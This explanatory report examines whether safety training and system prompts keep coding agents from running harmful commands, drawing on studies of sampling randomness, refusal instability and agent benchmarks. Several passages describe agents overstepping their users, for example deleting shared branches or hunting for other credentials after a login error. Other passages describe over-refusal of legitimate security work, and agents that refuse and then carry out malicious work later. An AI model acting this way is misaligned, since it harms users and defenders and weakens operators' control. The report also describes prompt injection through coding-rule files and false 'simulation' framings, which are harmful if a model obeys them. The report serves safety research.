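# Do safety training and system prompts reliably stop coding agents from running malicious commands?

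## What decides whether a coding agent runs a command?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that programmers use to operate a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in a loop, sometimes running dozens of commands before it reports back. The commands run on a real machine, with whatever access the programmer has given the agent.

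That access changes what safety means for a language model. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, a security analysis of the open-source agent OpenClaw, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out that most safety work on language models has tried to prevent harmful text, whereas the danger of a coding agent lies in what it does. A model that never writes anything offensive might still delete somebody's files.

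Safety training and the system prompt are two protections that work through the model itself. Safety training takes place after a model has learned to predict text, and teaches it to decline harmful requests and distrust instructions from people who aren't authorized to give them. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator, the company or person who runs the agent, that the program gives the model before the user's request. How reliable these protections are depends on what happens between a request and a command.

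### From a request to a command

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test (a small program that checks whether another program works as it should). The agent might run the tests to see which one fails, read the error, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses nearly the same example.

The language model takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the input and carries out the actions.

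The programmer's request is only a small part of what the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what OpenAI's harness assembles before the first step. The harness includes base instructions for the particular model, a list of the available tools (among them one that runs shell commands), and a message that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. It then adds any standing instructions from the user or the project, a note of the current folder, and finally the request. Each message has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system to developer to user to assistant (the model's own earlier output). The base instructions and developer messages together serve as a system prompt. The harness attaches the role labels, but the model gives system text more weight than user text only to the extent that training has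 taught it to.

All of this text makes up the model's context. The model generates a continuation of the context piece by piece. This process is partly random, so a second run on the same context can produce a different continuation. The continuation may be a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. Here the model would probably generate a call to the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the tests in many JavaScript projects.

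Nothing has happened on the machine yet. The harness reads the tool call, runs the command, appends the output to the context, and queries the model again. The model can now see the error message, so its next tool call might open the file named in it. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

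Command output and file contents, including text written by strangers, go into the same context as the programmer's instructions. When the context reaches its maximum size, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An instruction such as "don't touch the database" may therefore no longer be in the context a few hours after the programmer typed it. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a project file that the harness loads in every session.

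### Where each protection acts

A model produces the output y with probability p(y | c, θ), where c is the text in its context and θ stands for its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set.

Developers use safety training to change the model's parameters θ before release, so its effects carry into every conversation. The system prompt changes the context c. An operator can rewrite it quickly, but the model's output also depends on all the other text in the context. Both methods only lower the probability of a harmful output y.

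Permissions and sandboxes leave that probability more or less alone and act on y once the model has produced it. A permission rule tells the harness to run, block or ask about a given kind of command, and a sandbox is an enclosure, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files and network connections a running command can reach. Anthropic's documentation on permissions draws the line sharply: the harness enforces the rules, and instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts without altering what the harness allows. (There is some overlap. A rule that forbids a whole tool also removes that tool from the model's context.)

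A programmer who does not want the agent to publish code to a shared repository can say so in the project's instructions, and the model will usually comply. Or she can add a rule that blocks the publishing command, and the harness will reject any call that matches the rule, whatever is in the model's context. Codex uses both text and enforcement. Its prompt describes the sandbox, which helps the model avoid commands that would fail, but the operating system does the blocking and would still do so if the description were deleted.

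In a May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic groups system prompts with training because both act on a probabilistic model, changing what an agent tends to do but not what it could do.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its first phase of training, a model can continue all kinds of text, including text about breaking into computers, but it has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency later, usually by combining several methods.

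The simplest training method is demonstration. People, or another model following a written policy, produce examples that pair a request with the response the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. Preference feedback needs only a judge to pick the better of two responses to the same request. The developer fits a scoring model to many such choices, then trains the language model towards responses that score well. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model acts, something grades the result, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Grades can come from preference scores or from a program that checks what the agent did in a simulated task. Simulated tasks suit coding agents because the grade can cover a whole series of actions.

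OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document for one of its coding models, describes an automated pipeline that generated prompts, code snippets and machine set-ups involving malware. OpenAI used these to train the model to refuse some requests outright, give only background or defensive information in reply to others, and handle ambiguous cases without refusing too often. Anthropic describes reinforcement learning in which Claude encounters planted instructions in simulated web pages and is rewarded when it identifies them and declines to comply.

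Developers have most commonly trained models to refuse unsafe requests, according to the related-work survey in *ALTSTEER* (2026). OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says the traditional version teaches the model to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's intent. This works for openly malicious prompts but is brittle when the user hides the intent. The paper proposes grading the model's output instead, with penalties that grow with the severity of the harm and a reward for being helpful within those limits.

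This only partly applies to coding agents. An agent can explain a technique in general terms, or do the harmless part of a job and decline the rest. But an individual command, such as one that deletes a database, either runs or does not, so the agent has no cautious, high-level version to offer instead.

### Four routes to a harmful command

So far, the request and everything else have been innocent. Things can go wrong in at least four ways, and each requires something quite different of the model.

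**A malicious user** wants something harmful, such as malware. The model would have to notice the purpose of the request, which the user sometimes states. Often the request could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. People who defend computers write attack code to test them, and OpenAI gives the example of low-level kernel engineering (work on the core of an operating system), which can involve techniques similar to those of malware. A user can also lie, or split the job into parts that each look harmless. A permission prompt is little use here, because the attacker is the one who answers it.

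In a **prompt injection** attack, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in material that the agent reads. In the version that *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines for coding tools, a user gives an instruction about a codebase and brings in outside resources, such as a project template or a file of coding guidelines. The attacker has put an instruction in one of those resources, and the agent runs commands that the user never authorised while completing the user's task.

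Here the model would have to identify where a sentence came from and whether its author has any authority over the agent. OpenAI trains for this with an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the sources of instructions. Knowing the source is not always enough, because projects are full of files that legitimately tell an agent what to do, such as setup guides, style rules and notes on how to run the tests. Liu and colleagues planted their commands in coding-rule files, which developers import so that the agent will follow them. A model that ignored all instructions found in files would be safe from this attack but would do its job poorly. The model also has to determine whether a given instruction belongs to the task, and the planted command may look ordinary.

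**A harmful program can look ordinary.** The agent runs a command that the task plainly calls for, and the harm is in the code that the command sets off, so nothing in the agent's context asks for anything bad. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration specifies. Git, the standard version-control tool, can execute scripts stored in a project's folder, which is why Anthropic's harness, in the mode where a person approves commands, requests approval before moving to a new folder and running git there. Shan and colleagues put this weakness in its own category, which includes altered settings for trusted tools and packages whose names imitate popular ones. They also explain that agents can't simply be blocked from running outside code, because installing a project's dependencies requires downloading and executing code that other people wrote.

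The model would have to recognize what a program will do before running it, which may require reading files it has not opened or a package that is not yet on the machine. In the notation above, the evidence may be entirely missing from c. Training could still help by making the model inspect unfamiliar code first, but a disposition to refuse malicious requests does not apply when the request itself is not malicious.

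**Overstepping** happens when an agent, with no attacker involved, goes further in pursuing the user's goal than the user would have approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives cases adapted from an internal incident log. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server. Another agent met a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other credentials. OpenAI has the same worry about short instructions like "clean the folder", which can translate into commands that permanently destroy data.

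In these cases the model would have to notice the limits of what the user authorised. It may also need to know something about its surroundings, for instance that other people are using a database it takes for a test copy. Anthropic calls the first kind of failure overeagerness and the second an honest mistake. Neither involves hostile text that might arouse suspicion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a response that uses both training and the system prompt. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. OpenAI also added text to the prompt so that the agent would raise such conflicts with the user before going on.

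Anthropic lists one further cause that needs no attacker, a model pursuing its own goal. In its March 2026 post, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

### Refusal rate, over-refusal and attack success rate

Testers measure how often an agent declines both malicious and legitimate requests. In a hypothetical test with 100 of each, an agent that declines 90 of the malicious requests has a refusal rate of 90%. If it also declines 8 of the legitimate ones, its over-refusal rate is 8%. Both rates are needed because an agent that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

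The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve what the attacker wanted. If, for 4 of the 10 malicious requests that got through, the agent tried to help but produced something that did not work, the attack success rate is 6%, even though the agent failed to refuse 10% of the time.

For prompt injection, the tester sets up 20 scenarios, each with its own task, files and attacker's goal, and tries each one 5 times. Of the 100 attempts, 7 succeed, across 4 scenarios. The attack success rate can correctly be reported as 7% of attempts or as 20% of scenarios, counting a scenario as lost if any attempt on it succeeds. The same 7 successes could have fallen in as few as 2 scenarios or as many as 7, so the per-scenario rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 35% with the same per-attempt rate.

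The measures suit some routes better than others. Refusal rate works well for malicious users but badly for prompt injection, because the agent can defeat an attack without refusing anything. Liu and colleagues count an attack as unsuccessful whether the agent refuses the command or ignores the planted instruction and continues its work. When a harmful program looks ordinary, there is no malicious request to refuse, so testers can score only the outcome. Overstepping involves no attacker, so testers cannot count successful attacks. OpenAI built a separate evaluation for overstepping, which checks whether the agent preserves the user's own changes and avoids destructive actions.

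## Why can the same request be refused once and carried out the next time?

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually by a random draw. That token joins the context, and the model scores the vocabulary again. Two runs on the same request can diverge at any of these draws.

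### Scores, probabilities and temperature

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, give the standard formula for the probability of token i:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a decoder setting that widens the differences between scores when it is low and narrows them when it is high.

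Suppose a model can only refuse a malicious request or comply with it, and refusing scores 3 higher. The chance of complying is then 1 / (1 + exp(3/T)), where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the chance is 4.7%, or about one run in 21. At T = 0.5, the lead of 3 counts as 6, and the chance falls to about 0.25%, or one run in 400. At T = 2, it rises to 18%.

Safety training and the system prompt both work by changing the scores. If better training widened refusal's lead from 3 to 5, the chance of complying at T = 1 would drop to 0.7%, though no finite lead would bring it to zero. If some text in the context narrowed the lead to 1, the chance would rise to 27%.

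Some decoders do cut the chance to zero, by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it needs to reach a chosen total probability such as 95%. In the example at T = 1, refusing alone has 95.3%, so the decoder would discard complying. But if the lead were 2.9 instead of 3, refusing would have 94.8%, and complying would remain possible with its full 5.2% chance. The cut-off therefore removes only options that are already rare.

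The two-option model is a simplification, because a language model doesn't output a single score for "refuse". A real refusal runs over many tokens and can begin in many ways ("I can't", "Sorry", "This looks like"). An agent might also start with a neutral sentence about reading the project first and only reach the decision later. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and the probability of refusal is the sum of those products over every answer that amounts to a refusal.

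### Why the opening words matter so much

When a model samples a reply, some tokens affect whether it refuses far more than others. Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changed the models of the time mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, and called this "shallow safety alignment". In one experiment, making simple refusal openings more likely was enough to make a model without safety training about as safe as one with it.

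A model tends to continue in keeping with what it has already written, so an unlucky random choice in the first few tokens can determine the whole reply. After "I can't help with that", almost any likely continuation is harmless, but after the first words of a helpful answer, the likely continuation is the rest of that answer. Training that has shifted the scores only at the opening no longer makes a refusal more likely by then. Qi and colleagues showed that attackers who can influence how a reply begins can exploit the same weakness.

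*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) builds a defence on this finding, since securing the opening token during decoding can make the rest of the reply safe. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that shallow alignment arises because models tend to stay consistent with earlier text, and that this tendency also leaves weaknesses well beyond the opening. On this view, protecting the first few tokens is not enough, and a model needs to be able to recover at any point in its output.

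*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow. It proposes training the model to write a short assessment of the request, followed by a token that records its decision. When the paper compares token probabilities with and without this training, the differences now spread over the assessment and peak around the decision. This training seems better suited to agents, many of which write out some reasoning before they act. The outcome can still vary by chance, because the decoder also samples the tokens of the assessment.

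### What temperature zero does and doesn't fix

As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting decoders skip the random draw and take the top token. In the two-option example, the model would then refuse every time, but it would comply every time in a context where complying scored even slightly higher. Temperature zero makes a model more consistent, which is a benefit only when the top-scoring answer is the safe one.

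A model on a shared server isn't perfectly consistent even then, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so if one adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. The same batch would produce the same output again, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

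Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test, they took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26.

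*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the top token only where two scores almost tie. Rounding would not overturn a refusal that leads by 3 at that token. But the tie may come earlier, between two harmless words, and every later score then depends on slightly different text. The effect on averages can still be small. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of the same 1,540 questions on a hosted model at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers.

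Someone who wants repeatable behaviour can also fix the seed, the number from which a decoder generates its "random" draws. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the decoder picks the same tokens. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial providers offer a seed setting but promise only best-effort repeatability, because their underlying systems change. Temperature is not always adjustable. Yagubyan (2026) notes in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that most providers set it to 1.0 by default and that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had no temperature setting. These controls are for developers who call a model directly. Users of a finished coding agent can change only the settings that its harness exposes.

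### How often small chat models change their answer

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted December 2025) provides the most direct measurement of unstable refusals. The study gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

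Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. Some of this variation comes from generating the answers at different temperatures. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between the five seeds when the temperature was held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
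| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial help, rather than between refusal and full compliance. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed results across all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure comes closer to measuring how often a model refuses a request once and fully complies the next time.

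Larsen also tested how well a single answer represents a model's usual behaviour, using only Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, one answer matched the majority of the five answers 98.7% of the time. The agreement fell to 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single answer was one of the five that made up the majority. The measure is also more useful to a tester than to an operator, because it counts a request with four refusals and one compliance as refused, even though that one compliance might lead an agent to delete a database.

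Lowering the temperature made the models more consistent but did not make them comply less. The lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, came at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that the answers at that setting were sometimes too incoherent to help anyone. Another possible reason, based on the two-option formula, is that a higher temperature makes refusal more likely when the model favors complying.

Some of the instability comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge labeled the identical answers differently. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature zero. For Llama, the same check found only 1 case in 643. Larsen also had a second judge label both models' answers. Counting only answers on which the two judges agreed lowered the share of requests with mixed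 labels from 26.8% to 17.5%, so much of the instability remains.

How consistently models answered a request depended heavily on its subject. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Answers vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful, which is worrying for coding agents because so much security work could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes.

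These were small chat models, far weaker than those in current coding agents. They had no system prompt or tools, and none ran a command. Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

### What tools and many steps add

Access to tools changes how a model refuses, even before it takes any step. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still detect harmful requests but refuse them at a different threshold. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. This makes sense because the list of tools is part of the context, so the same request is a different input in a coding agent than in a chat window, and it gets a different score.

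*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found cases in which a model refused in words but made the unsafe tool call anyway. This happened with up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. Larsen's percentages therefore can't simply be applied to agents, whose rates could be higher or lower.

A different random draw usually changes the wording of a chat reply, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent it can change the action, whose result then goes into the context for everything that follows. A difference of one character may be enough to change what a command does. The command `git branch -d` deletes a branch only if git finds that its work has been merged elsewhere, while `git branch -D` deletes it regardless. Even if the decoder never draws at random, the context can differ between runs because a file has changed, a download fails, or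 a tool prints a new time or version number.

Yagubyan measured how much agents' behavior varies when the task and tools stay the same. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each at temperature 1.0. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the runs scored 0.87 for calling the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving them the same arguments (the details of what a tool should do). On vaguely worded tasks, the score for arguments fell to 0.52.

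Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments harmless because it did not predict which runs failed. That is reasonable for his tasks, since two searches for the same contact can differ in wording and both succeed. The conclusion does not extend to coding agents, whose tool is often just "run a shell command", with the command itself as the argument. Such an agent could list a folder in one run and erase it in the next by calling the same tool with different arguments.

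He also found that 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps, and suggests that monitors could focus on those steps. But even the hard tasks in his set needed only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run. The finding is therefore weak evidence about a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

Results seem to vary more between runs on longer tasks, though the evidence is thin and comes from tests of competence rather than refusal. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests car infotainment systems repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three steps came out the same every time, but those with more than seven varied, mostly because some runs failed to finish. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 simulated cockpit emergencies. In 31% of the model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least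 once and failed at least once.

The closest match in 2026 is *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety test that put 13 models into simulated workplaces, including one for software operations. Each model had tools and rules about what it could do, and another model played a user who tried to get it to break the rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model in the test, 3% of the combinations of scenario and attack led to a forbidden action in a single run, and 8% did so at least once in five runs. For the much older GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 42%. Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, whose messages also change from run to run and respond to what the agent does, as a real attacker's would, so the experiment doesn't isolate the agent's own randomness.

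A refusal may not last through a single conversation either. Asif and colleagues measured how often an agent that had at first refused went on to take the forbidden action after the user persisted or rephrased the request. This happened in 5% of such conversations for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

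## How often do agents refuse openly malicious requests?

Coding agents refuse most openly malicious requests but not all of them, even though these should be the easiest case for safety training because the request itself shows the harmful intent. Newer models are not always stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

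Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for the previous model, Claude Opus 5, describes the test. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious prompts that all break its usage policy, including requests for malware, for code that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic, and for software that monitors people without their consent. Another 61 prompts are sensitive but permitted, such as running tools that map a network or analysing the output of a penetration test (an attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems to find weak points). The models had Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt, but none of the extra safeguards that Anthropic may add in the released product. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times.

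| Model | Dual-use and benign requests helped with | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 91.55% | 92.37% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.64% | 90.25% |
| Opus 4.8 | 99.82% | 89.42% |
| Opus 5 | 99.82% | 89.00% |

Opus 5 failed to refuse about one malicious request in nine. The table doesn't show how many of those runs produced anything that worked. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are little more than a point apart on refusals, and with only 61 distinct prompts a gap that small may well be chance. (None of the eight percentages is a whole number of runs out of 610, so Anthropic probably dropped some runs or averaged them in some other way.)

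Opus 5 might carry out about seven of the 61 requests every time and refuse the other 54 every time, or it might carry out each of the 61 about once in nine runs. Someone who repeated a refused request would fail every time in the first case but soon succeed in the second. Larsen's results on small chat models suggest that the actual behavior is somewhere in between.

The ranking of the models changes with the test. Anthropic also gave them 112 harmful tasks to carry out through a graphical interface or a command line, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75%, eight points more than any other model in the comparison, and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%. Opus 5 had improved most on tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. In a separate automated audit, it cooperated with misuse less than any other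 model Anthropic tested. Yet it has the lowest refusal rate of the four models in the Claude Code table. A model's caution evidently depends on the kind of request, so a good score on privacy is weak evidence of how it will handle malware.

Models refuse nearly all requests for some kinds of harm. Opus 5 refused all 300 election-related chat prompts that violated Anthropic's policy and almost none of 300 benign ones. The fully trained models also refused to run a simulated influence campaign on social media, which Anthropic attributes to the scenarios clearly violating its policy. Requests about computer security often have an innocent explanation, while there is hardly any for a request to depress a candidate's turnout with fake accounts.

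### What a higher refusal rate costs

An engineer who defends a bank's network may ask an agent to scan it for weaknesses and write code that exploits one, to prove that the weakness is real. A criminal who wants to rob the bank may type the same request. If the rest of the context is also the same, the model assigns the same probability to every possible output in both cases, so any training that makes it refuse the criminal more often will make it refuse the engineer more often by the same amount.

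Most malicious requests aren't identical to a legitimate one, so developers have some room to improve. They can train the model to distinguish the two more accurately or to refuse more of everything that looks suspicious. Sonnet 5 seems to differ from Opus 5 mostly in the second way. It refused 3.4 percentage points more of the malicious requests but helped with 8.3 points fewer of the legitimate ones. Anthropic found the same pattern when comparing Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably, but it also over-refuses more.

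This trade-off gets worse as malicious requests get rarer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security requests is malicious and the rest resemble Anthropic's permitted set. Out of 100,000 requests, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 3 more of the 100 malicious ones than Opus 5, and fail to help with about 8,300 more of the legitimate ones. If half of the requests were malicious, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 1,700 more of them and fail to help with about 4,100 more of the legitimate ones. One could argue for the trade-off in the second case, but it is hard to defend in the first unless each extra piece of malware does enormous damage.

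Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* that coding models should refuse more reliably than chat assistants, because one lapse can produce a working program rather than just text. That seems right, but refusals can also harm security, since a defender who can't get help may leave a hole open. Much of the work of hardening a browser, for example, consists of looking for ways to break it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says the company has worked with Anthropic all year to harden Firefox with successive Claude models, and that each round has left fewer bugs to find.

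Refusing more malicious requests does not always mean helping with far fewer legitimate ones. Mythos 5 refused slightly more malicious requests than Opus 5 and helped with nearly as many legitimate ones. Still, no model in the table refused more than 93% of the malicious requests, and the model that refused the most failed about one in twelve legitimate requests.

Anthropic avoids part of the problem by finding out who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products released in November use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The application provides the one fact that would distinguish the bank's engineer from the criminal, which a model can't infer from the request.

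Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. They block penetration testing and exploit writing, and an older Opus model answers instead. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, much of the earlier blocking probably stopped nobody dangerous. These are classifier blocks rather than refusals by the model, but classifier designers face the same choice about which requests to allow. Opus 5's safeguards now let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block searching for them in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders.

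### Requests that don't mention the harm

Malicious users can hide their intent. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that describe a series of legitimate operations without revealing their combined effect. To refuse such a request, a model has to work out that effect itself.

The researchers built a set of about 2,200 such requests. They divided cybersecurity into areas and sub-areas, generated requests for each with the intent removed, and had several language models check that the harm was still there. They tried the requests on nine models in OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents. How safely the agents behaved varied widely across areas of security, which is a good reason to be wary of any test that covers only a few kinds of attack, as a set of 61 prompts may well do.

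Xu and colleagues also compared relying on the model to refuse a harmful prompt before it acts with using a guardrail, an additional check that examines each step the agent is about to take. Checking each step caught considerably more of the harmful cases, although a non-trivial share still got through.

This result supports the idea that implicit intent weakens refusal. If the agents had recognised the harm in the prompt and gone ahead anyway, checking again at every step would have helped less. The improvement suggests that much of the evidence of harm appears only as the work progresses. Xu and colleagues got part of the same benefit by having the model imagine, before running anything, the actions it would take and their likely consequences. So the models could apparently foresee some of the harm, but they did not do so reliably without being prompted to.

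However, if a request consists of legitimate operations, some of the people who send it will have legitimate reasons. Xu and colleagues designed their requests to be verifiably malicious underneath, and checked them with a panel of models that were instructed to look for hidden harm. An agent in ordinary use has no such instruction, and if it assumed the worst about every technical request, it would again refuse too many legitimate ones.

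A user can also lie about the purpose of a request. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions that in August hackers convinced the agent in Cursor, a popular code editor, that a break-in was only a simulation, and used the agent to attack seven companies. Mediasat gives the story one sentence and no source, so it deserves some caution. Even if the story is wrong, the weakness is real, because security professionals do run simulated break-ins and a model usually has no way to check whether it is taking part in one.

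Stories of this kind also work on models in chat. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, its reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate, so a better model is not necessarily harder to persuade. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist after the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. The reviewers had noticed a similar susceptibility to fiction and role-play in Opus 5.

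### Malicious code that is already there

Researchers were testing the misuse of agents by 2024. AgentHarm, a benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested agents on a broad range of harms, while RedCode, by Guo and colleagues, focused on agents that run risky code or write harmful programs. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a coding agent's refusal depends on what is already in its working folder.

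Saha and colleagues' benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three settings. In the first, the agent starts in an empty folder and receives one of 182 requests to write a malicious program. Some requests name the kind of attack, and others only describe what the program should do. In the second, the folder holds one of 100 unfinished malicious files, which the agent has to complete. In the third, the agent gets one of 180 malicious projects spread over several files, with a single piece missing. The researchers tested seven models from five families, mainly in OpenHands.

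The researchers also followed each attack further than most testers do. A language model judged whether the agent had refused and whether its output was harmful. If the output was harmful, software checked the code for syntax errors, and a separate agent tried to run it in an isolated environment. The researchers compared the judge's labels with their own on 100 outputs and found only three disagreements. In each, one of the two labels was uncertain.

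In the empty folder, the agents agreed to 61% of the requests. They produced something harmful in 58% of cases, the code was free of syntax errors in 52%, and it ran from start to finish in 27%, so fewer than half of the agreements ended in a working program. This is not very reassuring, because a person with some skill can often repair a program that nearly works, and a more capable model would leave less to repair.

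When the folder contained one unfinished file, nearly all of the capable models agreed to almost every request, and the attack success rate averaged about 71% across the seven models. When it contained a whole project, the average was about 75%, and 32% of the cases produced a program that ran.

These figures are consistent with agents finding malice harder to spot when it is spread over a workspace, but they don't quite establish it. Most of the change came with the first file, and going from one file to many added only about four points. The task also changed, because the agent only had to fill a gap in someone else's malicious program rather than write a whole one. Each missing piece may look ordinary by itself, and these models routinely fill gaps in code. The agents may have failed to notice what the code was for, or they may have noticed and treated the small remaining job as harmless.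 Training a model to read the surrounding files before it writes anything would help with the first failure but do little for the second.

The benchmark provides less evidence about the effect of a request's wording. An agent based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, accepted 51% of requests that described an attack without naming it. That is below the 61% average for all seven models on all the requests in the empty folder. The 51% figure alone doesn't show whether leaving out the incriminating words made any difference.

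### Refusals that don't last

Saha and colleagues also found that the attack success rate was 1.6 times as high, on average, when a model ran inside an agent as when the same model ran on its own. In the logs, they found agents that had refused at first but then did the work in a later step, while planning or using tools. Asif and colleagues saw agents give way when a simulated user kept pressing them, whereas the agents in Saha and colleagues' runs could give way in the course of their own work.

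An agent can refuse a malicious request and later carry it out because a refusal doesn't necessarily stop the loop. In a chat window, a refusal usually ends the matter until the user writes again. An agent's harness may query the model again without the user, and the model may not refuse the second time. By then, the context also contains a plan, some files and the results of a few commands, which look like a job in progress. A model that tends to continue in keeping with earlier text could follow either the refusal or the job. Saha and colleagues attribute the change to repeated reasoning and feedback from tools, which they say weaken the earlier decision. Their logs show that the change happens, but not which of these influences contributes more.

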